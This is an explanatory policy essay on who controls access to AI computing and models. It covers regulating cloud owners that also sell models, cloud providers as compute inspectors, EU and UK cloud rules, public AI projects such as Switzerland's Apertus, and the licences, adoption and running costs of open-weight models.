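Suppose a cloud owner has 100,000 free chips and also sells its own model. Its model division wants 60,000 chips, a rival developer wants 60,000 and a university wants 20,000. Using a chip itself earns the owner $3 an hour. The rival offers $4 and the university $2.80. However, each hour the rival gets also improves a competing model, which costs the owner $1.50 in lost sales. (All these numbers are invented.)

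The rival's $4 is therefore worth only $2.50 to the owner. The owner serves its own division first, then the university, and the highest bidder gets what remains. The table shows what each rule would change on its own.

| Rule | Owner's model division | Rival | University | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | The owner counts its lost sales against the rival's offer. |
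| Equal terms, with chips shared in proportion to requests | 43,000 | 43,000 | 14,000 | Everyone gets about 71% of what they asked for. |
| Duty to serve | 60,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | The owner has refused nobody outright, so it already complies. |
| Separation | 40,000 | 60,000 | 0 | An independent cloud company has no model sales to lose and sells to the highest bidders. |
| Interoperability | 60,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | The rival can take its other work elsewhere, if another cloud has chips. |
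| Price limit of $2.50 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | The rival is now worth only $1 an hour to the owner and stays last in line. |

A price limit alone can backfire. If the limit were below $1.50, the owner would do better to leave chips idle than to rent them to its rival. Requiring equal terms is not enough either, because the owner could charge everyone $3.90. The rival would pay, the university would drop out, and the owner's division would only be moving money within the company.

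Separation removes the reason to hold back the rival, but it doesn't help the university, and an independent cloud company can still favour some customers over others. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore recommend combining separation with equal terms. A legislature that wanted the university to get its full 20,000 chips would have to give it priority by law or provide it with public computing capacity.

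### Cloud providers as inspectors

The law could also use the cloud companies' position to police their customers. Banks already have to check who their clients are and act against money laundering. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose similar duties for companies that supply the computing for the most advanced AI. These companies would have four roles:

- As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. The paper judges existing security good enough against opportunists but not against well-resourced, persistent experts.
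- As record keepers, they would store information on who used how much compute. They already collect much of it for billing.
- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities, the amount of computation and whether a large job is training or inference. They could not check which data a customer trains on without looking at its code and data.
- As enforcers, they would cut off customers who break the rules. Closing an account is easy, but blocking one particular model is not yet possible without seeing what the customer runs.

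If a law required developers to notify the government before training a model above a certain size, cloud companies would ask for proof of notification before releasing the chips, then compare each developer's actual use with what it had declared. These companies would need common reporting standards, since a developer could otherwise split a large job among several clouds to stay below the limit.

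The paper bases its American case study on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The export rule of November 2026 revives part of the idea, because a data centre's customers can affect whether an exporter needs a licence.

Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to in-house computing as well, so Google could not avoid them by calling its own use internal. Google would then be inspecting itself, so a government would need another way to check its reports. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because the duties would apply only to customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. But those customers include the developers that a cloud owner with its own model has most reason to obstruct.

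### A duty to serve and a duty to screen

An electricity company cannot cut off power to a weapons manufacturer just because it disapproves of weapons. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that a government should not depend on a model that its vendor can withdraw. By that standard, Anthropic should not have tried to limit how the armed forces used its models. The paper recommends that governments use open-weight models instead, and notes that emerging federal procurement standards already require irrevocable rights of use.

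Heim and colleagues, by contrast, want cloud companies to refuse customers who break the law, and to be free to set and enforce their own safety conditions in contracts. That freedom would let a company refuse a customer for commercial reasons and call it a safety measure.

One possible compromise is to regulate AI providers like airlines, which must check passengers' identities and deny boarding for specified violations. A law could list the grounds on which a provider must refuse service, require it to state the ground for each refusal, and oblige it to serve everyone else. Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal is compatible with such a law. They even mention licensing every user of a cloud or model, or making providers liable for what their customers do, though they acknowledge that the cost of compliance could keep new companies out.

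The compromise works best when it relies on facts a cloud company can check, such as a customer's identity or the size of a job. It is harder to apply to models. A strict duty to serve would make refusals like those within Anthropic's safety margin hard to defend. An equal-terms rule could also entitle outside developers to a new model as soon as the company's own product teams have it. The law would need a safety-testing exception for models still too dangerous to release, and a company could abuse that exception to get a head start.

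### Rules adopted or proposed since 2025

The European Union has gone furthest. On 8 December 2026 it made Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a law that imposes special duties on the largest digital platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, both have led the market for nearly two decades, and their proprietary technology makes it hard for businesses to leave. The companies have six months to comply.

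Neither cloud met the Act's numerical thresholds, so the decision rests on a wider assessment of their power, which included AI. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position* (June 2026) describes the companies' AI tools and partnerships as a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud.

Amazon announced an appeal and Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google Cloud, according to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026). The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, had also called for an investigation of Google. The omission matters more for AI than for cloud services in general, because Google owns more AI compute than any other company. In a formal economic model from an April paper also called *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), Google and OpenAI face the conditions most likely to lead a company to shut out competitors.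 The paper states that its figures for individual companies are not proper estimates.

It is also uncertain how well the Act fits cloud services. The Commission opened a separate inquiry into this in November 2025, and the Open Markets Institute wants the duties amended. Another EU deadline follows in January 2027, this one on fees for switching between clouds, but GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) points out that moving the application itself is still the hard part.

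Britain has so far relied on voluntary commitments from cloud companies. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose binding rules on a company that it gives "strategic market status". In July 2025, after almost two years of work, the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended considering this status for AWS and Microsoft. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to pursue it for now, citing changes the companies had already made, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. It instead accepted non-binding commitments on egress fees and interoperability, Tech Policy Press reported.

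By October the CMA thought more could be done for customers, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It is also considering strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027.

These measures mostly concern how easily customers can switch providers. None of them separates a cloud business from a model business or sets the price of a chip-hour.

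### Objections and replies

Opponents of utility regulation often warn of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Britain's retreat from a formal investigation shows that a regulator can settle for less than its own experts advised, but it does not prove capture. Some smaller cloud companies told the inquiry that the largest providers had unfair access to politicians and senior officials, and the law firm Steptoe said the CMA had become a "deal-maker". Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that the decision was sensible and pragmatic. A manager at Civo, a smaller cloud company, replied that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. Separation leaves less room for such bargaining, because a company either owns the forbidden business or does not.

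Another objection is that nobody can regulate the price of a product that changes every month. Chip rents have risen quickly, so a rate fixed in January could be far too low by December. Setting prices for models is even harder, since a provider may replace one before a regulator finishes studying its costs. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's basic structure changes much more slowly than its products. They also argue that by the time a regulator fully understands a technology, its owners may be too powerful to regulate.

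Their reply is more convincing for clouds than for models. Sitaraman himself recounts in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the small Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat the American giants' models with a fraction of their resources. A regulator could cap cloud prices without capping model prices. It could also require equal terms without setting any price, although auditors would have to keep up with new versions.

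The objection about investment is more serious. If a company has to share what it builds, it may build less, and its rivals may rent instead of building their own. The Supreme Court raised this worry in 2004, in a case about access to Verizon's telephone network. The April *Inference Bottleneck* paper adds that separating related businesses loses the savings from running them together, and recommends separation only as a last resort, after rules on conduct.

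Narechania and Sitaraman answer that regulated prices can include a fair return, and that open access encourages investment by the companies that build on the infrastructure. Their main example is the internet, where they credit equal-access and separation rules with helping applications flourish. It provides little evidence on whether anyone would still sign leases worth hundreds of billions of dollars if a regulator limited the rent. Requiring equal terms threatens investment less than limiting prices does, because the owner can still charge whatever the market will pay. The objection is also weaker if taxpayers guarantee the loans, as Friar suggested, because the owner would then risk less of its own money.

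## The case for public provision

Rules for private owners can change who gets chips without ensuring that any particular user, such as a university, gets enough. Advocates of public provision want a public body to build, buy or fund what such users need. They call this approach public AI, meaning infrastructure and models that are publicly supported, open to the public, and controlled by publicly accountable bodies.

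### Why a public supplier

A company will build a model for a small language or a rare disease if enough customers will pay for it. Much of the benefit of research and teaching goes to people who never become customers, so companies tend to invest too little in them. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Swedish team trained GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT performed poorly in Scandinavian languages. Gaps like this can close while a public project is still under way, since commercial models also improve in smaller languages. The argument for public provision is stronger for work that has no buyer at any level of quality, such as open datasets that competitors could use for free.

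Advocates also worry about public services that depend on a few sellers. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a foreign government can end such a service overnight. A company can also do so for its own reasons, as Alibaba did when it withdrew the free version of its Qwen Code programming tool in April 2026. Tan and colleagues write, "Access is not governance, and it is not sovereignty," in reply to those who say that cheap chatbots already give everyone access. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues at Stanford University are more cautious about sovereignty. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026), they advise governments not to treat it as an end in itself, and to look for ways to widen their choices without losing access to the most capable systems.

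A public supplier can also decide which languages to train a model on, whose data to leave out and which values should guide the model's answers. Its staff learn what models cost and where they fail, which helps a government buy from companies and regulate them. For instance, a regulator setting a price limit for a cloud could compare the owner's stated costs with those of a public data centre.

Publishing a model's weights achieves only part of this, because somebody still has to run the model. Companies that host their own models also see where users get poor answers and can train the next version accordingly, whereas the users of an open model are scattered among many hosts that rarely share such data. Tan and colleagues therefore propose four principles:

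- **Public support:** governments fund data, the later training that makes a raw model useful, and inference, as well as the initial training.
- **Public access:** researchers, local communities and others outside the large companies can use and adapt competitive models.
- **Public accountability:** institutions that answer to the public, such as universities, national laboratories and nonprofits, host and maintain the models.
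- **Private commitments:** governments encourage or require companies to make promises about openness, safety and community control.

### A scale of publicness

Few projects meet all these conditions, so the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank Open Future developed a scale for the cases in between. Their white paper, *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), judges a project by three characteristics. Public attributes concern whether people can obtain the infrastructure, inspect it and connect it to other systems. Public functions are purposes such as better health care or civic participation. Public control means that the public oversees, funds or produces the infrastructure.

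A project is fully public only if it is open, serves a public purpose and is under public control. A company can use an open model for private ends, and a closed private system can serve a public purpose, but only as long as its owner chooses. A government can exercise public control without owning the project, by coordinating universities, nonprofits and companies.

| Level | What it covers | Example | Public control |
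|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components that companies share openly | PyTorch, a programming library from Meta | Low to moderate |
| 2 | Company platforms with a public purpose | Hugging Face's site for sharing models | Low |
| 3 | Public computing | The EU's AI Factories | Moderate to high |
| 4 | Publicly provided components | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech | High |
| 5 | A complete open system on commercial compute | OLMo, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI | Low over compute |
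| 6 | A complete open system on public compute | Alia, a model from Barcelona's public supercomputing centre | Moderate to high |

Three hypothetical schemes show how the scale works. In the first, a city buys 5,000 chatbot accounts for its teachers. The purpose is public, but the scheme does not reach even level 1 because the teachers can neither inspect the model nor keep it if the vendor leaves. In the second, a culture ministry pays for 3,000 hours of recorded speech in a minority language, publishes the recordings under an open licence and lets a board of speakers and librarians decide what to add, which puts the scheme at level 4. In the third, six universities train a medical model on a rented commercial cloud and publish everything, which puts them at level 5. They would reach level 6 by moving the work to a national supercomputer.

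The levels do not form a strict ranking. Control is high at level 4 and low at level 5, because the scale compares single components with complete systems. Even level 6 is less independent than it sounds, since Sieker and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the white paper that public data centres still rely on Nvidia's chips. The three characteristics are more informative than the level number. For example, they show that running an open model on its own machines would address the city's main weakness.

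### Four ways for a state to provide AI

Governments differ in how much of the work they do themselves. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) examines the programmes of nine governments, including the United States, China, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. It counts any government effort to develop AI infrastructure as public AI, even if citizens have little say in that effort. It identifies four approaches, which many countries combine.

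In outsourced provision, the government pays companies to supply AI. India invited bids for computing capacity and obtained access to more than 18,000 chips from ten companies, which keep the machines and offer discounted rates for an initial 36 months. India gives work first to the lowest bidders, which led to complaints that these bidders would supply chips near the end of their useful life. A government can move quickly this way, as the United States did with its NAIRR pilot for researchers, which relies largely on company donations. However, officials learn little about the technology, which makes them worse at negotiating the next contract. They also become dependent on the companies they pay, and the contracts can strengthen companies that already dominate the market.

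In networked collaboration, universities and research institutes receive public money and make the technical decisions. New York State, for example, pays for Empire AI, a shared computing centre that it placed at the university in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful. This approach trains researchers and builds expertise outside the large companies. But it needs steady funding and a lot of coordination, and a research network may have little capacity to run services for the general public.

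A state that owns or invests in companies can direct AI development through them. Sitaraman and Parek call this state-corporate fusion and find it in China and the Emirates. Members of the Emirati royal families invest in AI companies and also head government agencies. Fusion gives leaders a great deal of influence over what companies build, but it also entangles the state's skills and interests with those of the companies, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a decision serves the public or the investors.

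With a public option, the government builds and runs a service that competes with private ones. Japan's ABCI computing system, for example, is open to companies as well as to public researchers. This approach builds the most expertise within the state and reduces its dependence on private operators, but it requires the largest and longest commitment of money and skilled staff. The government also still depends on hardware suppliers.

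Sitaraman and Parek argue that outsourcing will "invariably" lower state capacity. Their evidence is mostly about how programmes were designed, and many were too new in 2025 to have results. A government with no AI engineers might learn more from a well-supervised contract than from a public option it cannot staff.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is one of the most complete public models so far. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), mostly as a networked collaboration. They released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in more than 1,000 languages.

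Most of the resources were public. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS contributed over 10 million chip-hours on its Alps supercomputer, and the ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, provided funding. Each Alps chip is roughly as powerful as an H100, so the hardware OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could have supplied as many chip-hours in about six hours. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website also names the telephone company Swisscom as a strategic partner.

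Besides the weights, anyone can download the model's training data, code, training recipes and intermediate versions, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). A published charter sets out the principles that should guide the model's answers. The developers used only openly available data and excluded websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers, even when older collections already contained the pages. The licence permits commercial use, but users must agree to an acceptable use policy before downloading the weights.

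Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. It accepts images and audio, handles inputs four times as long and can reason step by step before answering. The table gives percentage scores for the larger model before its final training as an assistant. OLMo 3 is also fully open, while Alibaba has published the weights of Qwen3.5 but not its training data.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70 billion) | Apertus 1.5 (70 billion) | OLMo 3 (32 billion) | Qwen3.5 (27 billion) |
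|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 36.0 | 43.8 | 48.0 | 78.0 |
| Exam questions in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 56.3 | 59.3 | 49.1 | 78.6 |
| Mixed reasoning problems (BBH) | 58.5 | 68.2 | 78.8 | 91.7 |
| Cause and effect in less common languages (XCOPA) | 69.9 | 68.0 | 59.5 | 67.3 |

Apertus improved considerably on knowledge and reasoning, but it is far behind a company's model less than half its size. It does best on some multilingual tests, which fits its purpose. Once fully trained, the smaller version also follows instructions better than every model the team compared it with, including those with undisclosed data. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in CSCS's announcement (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

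Some organisations find Apertus good enough. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a company. Others still prefer a commercial model. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* describes how the web agency tested that version in a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich. At the time, the public version of the chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in that OpenAI family. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) reported that early users had called Apertus "unusable" and that weaknesses on key tasks still limited it. Ibrahim also reported more than four million downloads in the first year, while Tan and colleagues counted six million a month for a single small model from Meta.

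Apertus also shows how hard it is to steer a model toward public values. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) found that the first version reproduced biases found in large commercial systems. For version 1.5, the team added a short stage of training on the charter. A second AI model criticises an answer against the charter, and Apertus revises the answer in response. Training then makes Apertus more likely to give the improved answer when given only the original question.

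The Swiss team chose Alibaba's Qwen3.6 to criticise Apertus's answers. Apertus followed the charter more closely when it criticised its own answers, winning 73.2% of comparisons against 67.4% with Qwen as the critic, but its mathematics scores fell by about 3%. The team released the larger model without this stage because it seemed to damage the model's mathematics, and later traced the problem to a configuration error. Commercial developers make similar compromises. Because the Swiss team published its own, outsiders can debate whether protecting the mathematics scores was worth following the charter less closely.

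### Running public models for everyone

A person without suitable hardware needs somebody else to run Apertus. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, runs it internationally on computing capacity from donors in several countries. Anyone can try the smaller model in a browser without an account, while the larger one is available through the utility's chat service (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). Software developers have a separate platform. In Switzerland, CSCS has started its own inference service for academics.

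These services help people who cannot use an openly licensed model because they lack the data, computers or skills, a problem that Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe for the United Nations University in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*. But services that rely on donated capacity may not last, because donors can withdraw it. A public service with a budget would be more dependable, though it would still have to ration use once demand exceeded its capacity.

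The Apertus team has also begun to obtain user feedback, which open models usually lack. In September 2026, Proton, a Swiss company known for private email, agreed to pass on comments that users of its Lumo assistant volunteer (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026). These comments are less informative than the full records a company can collect from its own chatbot, but users know what they are sharing.

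### State power, poor choices and the sellers' share

A government that ran the AI assistants in every school and clinic could record what people ask or adjust the answers to suit itself. Governments want AI for policing and tax collection as well as for teaching. The Mozilla Foundation, which supports public AI, warns against depending too much on governments and wants neither governments nor large technology companies to be able to decide AI's future alone.

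Full publication offers some protection, since outsiders can examine the model and run their own copy. Bajour, a local news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus on its own machines and uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. No official can see those searches or switch them off. People who use a government-hosted service have less protection, because they cannot easily check which version they are using or what the operator records. Tan and colleagues would like researchers to have more data on how people use open models, but a government bent on surveillance would also want a central store of such data. Asking users for consent as Proton does, strictly limiting storage and making the operator independent of ministers would reduce this risk.

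Officials may also choose badly. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023), an early argument for public AI, warned that public systems might struggle to compete in some areas and that public bodies might fall short on transparency and participation. Several European countries separately used public supercomputers to train models for their own languages. Tan and colleagues concede that splitting the available computing this way left no project with enough for a leading model. OpenEuroLLM, a joint project of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million chip-hours on four European systems, but Tan and colleagues call the quality of its models so far "unremarkable" compared with the best open models from companies.

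Supporters of public provision reply that public institutions also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. These are selected successes, so they are weak evidence of how often public projects fail. Supporters argue more persuasively that governments already spend money on AI, so the choice is often between buying another year of a closed service and paying for something others can reuse. If a public project publishes its data and code, a later team can salvage useful parts even when the model disappoints.

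The last objection is that most of the money governments spend on public AI will still go to the same chip and cloud companies. Apertus was trained on Nvidia hardware, and the Allen Institute used Google hardware for OLMo. Tan and colleagues point out that public funding for inference would also benefit Meta and others that build on open models, because cheaper inference leaves more of the profit to whoever sells the applications.

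Sieker and colleagues accept some of this dependence, since many public services run on commercial equipment. A state can still choose what it gets for its money. If it rents access to a closed model, it has nothing to run when the contract ends, whereas if it buys chips, it pays Nvidia's price but keeps the machines, and the seller cannot switch them off as easily as Anthropic switched off Fable 5. It will still need a supplier, and perhaps a foreign government's permission, to replace the chips when they wear out. British planners tried to keep their choice of future supplier open by picking Intel chips for Dawn, a Cambridge supercomputer in the national AI Research Resource. Intel's open programming tools also work with other companies' chips, whereas software written with Nvidia's CUDA tools tends to tie its users to Nvidia. When Sitaraman and Parek wrote in 2025, it was too early to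 tell whether choosing Intel would make the machine less competitive.

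## The case for open release

A buyer who has a copy of a model's weights can keep running the model after a contract ends, a developer closes or a government orders a shutdown. Supporters of open release argue that publishing weights not only protects users from such cut-offs but also lets outsiders examine models, lowers prices through competition, and allows small countries and firms to adapt models they could not have trained themselves. How much a user benefits depends on what the developer publishes and who pays for the hardware.

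### Degrees of release

AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman places the options on a six-step scale from fully closed to fully open, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). Most of the present debate concerns four arrangements.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that when people use a model through an API, hidden software may change their text before it reaches the model and the answer after it leaves. Tan and colleagues add that outside researchers often cannot verify which version of a model they are testing, or whether the public uses the same one.

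In a gated download, the developer gives the model file only to people who accept its terms or pass a check. Apertus, the Swiss public model, is released this way. Once somebody has the file, the gate does little to limit how they use it, and the developer relies on its licence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such licences as hard to enforce.

Anyone can download, run and retrain a model with open weights. They can also read the probability it assigns to every possible next word, whereas an API may return only the chosen words.

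Open-source AI adds the code and enough information about the training data for somebody else to build a similar model.

| Arrangement | Run privately | Alter | Audit | Reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | No | Only in ways the provider offers | Answers only, while the provider permits it | No |
| Gated download | Yes, once admitted | Yes, within the licence | Answers and weights | No |
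| Open weights | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, within the licence | Answers and weights | No |
| Open-source AI | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, for any purpose | Also the code, and the training data or a full description of them | Approximately, with enough compute |

Auditors who can examine only a model's weights miss a good deal. For example, a model that scores well on an exam may have learned the questions during training, which outsiders will struggle to rule out without seeing the data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes that developers' transparency, as measured by a yearly index, improved in 2024 but declined again in 2025, with persistent gaps on data and compute.

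### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that users be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Users can do this properly only if they have what the developer would want when changing the system. The last draft of *The Open Source AI Definition* lists this as the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

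The developer does not always have to hand over the data themselves. In notes on the final version, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* sorts training data into four classes:

- Open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. The developer must share them.
- Public data, such as web pages that anyone can inspect while they stay online. The developer must say where to find them.
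- Obtainable data, which others can get, perhaps for a fee. The developer must say where.
- Unshareable data, such as patient records. The developer must describe them in detail, so that a hospital could assemble a similar collection from its own patients.

Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. A permissive licence is not enough, since Mixtral had one but Mistral did not release its training data.

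Some critics consider even this standard too weak. Peter Zaitsev, a software entrepreneur quoted in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, argued that a model isn't open source unless its training data are freely available to everyone. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software, also opposed the new one, and still did a year later (FOSS Force, 2025). The Initiative replies that requiring developers to publish all data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and rule out most medical models. That is a good reason for an exception, but the exception means outsiders must trust the developer's description of data they cannot check.

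*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that a model with an open-source licence may escape some reporting and oversight rules under the EU's AI Act, which gives companies a commercial reason to call models open source when they do not qualify. Critics call this "openwashing". However, in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), the Initiative welcomed the release of more training code for IBM's Granite and DeepSeek's R1. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies free digital tools for development, sets further conditions, and Stinckwich and colleagues report that no AI system has yet met its standard.

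### What the licences allow

Licence terms differ considerably among recent large releases. In *Mistral Large 4*, Cornelißen (2026) examined the licence for the model that the French company Mistral published on 29 October 2026. Companies may run the model internally, retrain it or build it into a product, but a company that sells access to models as a service needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use. The licence does not say exactly when a product with a free-form text box becomes such a service.

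China's Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement for Kimi K3 only from users with group revenue above $20 million, though very large products must display the model's name. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, its first open-weight language model, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. NVIDIA licensed Nemotron 3 Ultra under OpenMDW, a permissive licence designed for AI models (NVIDIA, 2026).

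Mistral's restriction weakens one of the main arguments for open release, which is that it protects users from being cut off. Most users of a very large model will rent it from a hosting company, so they are protected only if they can move to another host with the same model. If every host needs Mistral's consent, Mistral can limit which hosts they can move to. Llama's licence formally gives Meta more control, because Meta can revoke it. A copy on a user's own machine would keep working, but a bank or a ministry would hesitate to use it without a licence.

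### What users gain

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, people who ran open models on their own hardware kept access to them. Amazon (2026) said it published Ergo's weights to give customers control, because they wanted to run models on their own hardware or customise them with their own data. Mistral makes the same case to European governments and companies, and stresses that it trained Large 4 on European infrastructure.

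A fixed copy also lets researchers repeat an experiment years later, and many of them use open models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that, among research papers that used a single family of models, 22% used Alibaba's Qwen, 1.9% used Google's Gemma and 0.7% used OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices, so roughly 44% of these papers used an open-weight family.

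Adapting a model costs far less than training one. A common method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. A developer can train two narrow tables, one of 4,096 × 16 numbers and one of 16 × 4,096, and add their product to the original. The two tables contain 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many as the original. A small firm can do this with a few thousand of its own documents, or a language institute with recordings it has transcribed. The method works best when the model already has some ability in the language or subject, which is one reason it matters that Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

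### Adoption and prices

Chinese companies publish most of the open models that people use. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). American models led until the summer of 2025. By February 2026, about 70% of new adaptations started from a Chinese model, nearly always Qwen. These counts come from Hugging Face and are only a rough guide to use, because automated tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that serves millions of people may download a large one once.

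Usage data support the same conclusion. OpenRouter is a service that gives software developers access to models from dozens of companies. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows that open-weight models handled 31% of the platform's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Models from Chinese developers accounted for 83% of the open-weight tokens, according to *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models handled about 53% of all the platform's tokens in the week to 22 November.

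Better models explain part of the growth. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich.

Western companies have responded with large models of their own, which mostly trail the best Chinese ones. Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 each scored 32. In Amazon's comparison, Ergo beat Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on private tasks drawn from Amazon's businesses but lost to it on eight of nine public tests.

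Between early January and late November 2026, the average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell by 84%, from $0.88 to $0.14. OpenRouter attributes 28% of the drop, or about 21 of the 74 cents, to the direct effect of customers switching to cheaper open models. It attributes 33% to the reuse of stored input, which costs less to process. A shift towards input tokens, which cost less than output tokens, contributed another 16%. The full effect of open models may be larger, since closed developers may have cut prices to keep customers, but the breakdown does not measure this.

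In the same data, however, closed models still take nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter, with little more than a fifth of the tokens. Customers therefore pay roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. They could switch to an open model by changing a line of code, so many of them evidently think the closed models are worth the higher price. Open models probably have a smaller share elsewhere, because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service built for switching between models.

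### What it takes to run a trillion-parameter model

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, or weights, and the memory it occupies depends on how many bits store each one. At 16 bits, multiplying 1.1 trillion weights by two bytes each gives 2.2 terabytes. Amazon also offers 8-bit and 4-bit versions, which are smaller but may be less accurate. Their files are slightly larger than this calculation would suggest because they include scaling factors.

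Ergo uses only 55 billion of its weights for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts", in which a small component selects 8 of 256 blocks of weights for each token. This reduces the arithmetic needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different blocks.

Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory. The table uses an illustrative rent of $5 per chip-hour because real rents vary by supplier and contract.

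| Precision | Size of the weights | Chips needed to hold them | Chips for practical use | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.22 TB | 8 | 16 | $80 |
| 8 bits | 1.17 TB | 5 | 8 | $40 |
| 4 bits | 626 GB | 3 | 4 | $20 |

Running the model in practice takes more chips because the machine also has to store the text of every conversation in progress, and because the work divides most easily among four, eight or sixteen chips. Cornelißen reports similar recommendations for Mistral Large 4, which is almost as big, with eight B300 chips for the standard version and four of the related GB300 chips for a compressed one.

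Eight chips at a combined $40 an hour cost about $350,000 a year, not including engineers' pay. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens to run Ergo for a customer. The average request from a human user on OpenRouter has about 3,500 tokens. If 3,000 of them are input and 500 output, Amazon would charge 0.45 cents for the request. A hospital whose 1,000 employees each ask ten questions in an eight-hour day would send 1,250 requests an hour and pay Amazon about $5.60 an hour. Running its own copy would cost about seven times as much. The hospital would need to send nearly 9,000 requests an hour before its own copy became cheaper, assuming the chips could handle that many.

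For models of this size, open release alone lets most organisations choose between suppliers, but they still can't afford a machine of their own. A hospital might pay the extra $34 an hour to keep patient records on site. The newest models are even harder to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Tunguz, 2026) and would need at least 1.4 terabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter.

Open release does spread access to small models without anybody's help. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 or 5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and runs on a good laptop. Lambert and Brand find that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads. Small models also improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems from a year or less earlier.

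### Whether openness spreads power

David Gray Widder and colleagues argued in 2024 that open release can leave the distribution of power unchanged. A developer that publishes weights still has the data, computing capacity and human feedback records used to make them, so it alone can produce the next version. Outsiders can also learn little about how the model was made. In a passage quoted by *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), Widder and colleagues call open models "effectively wrappers around closed models". The 2025 paper adds that companies that build on such a model may come to depend on its developer.

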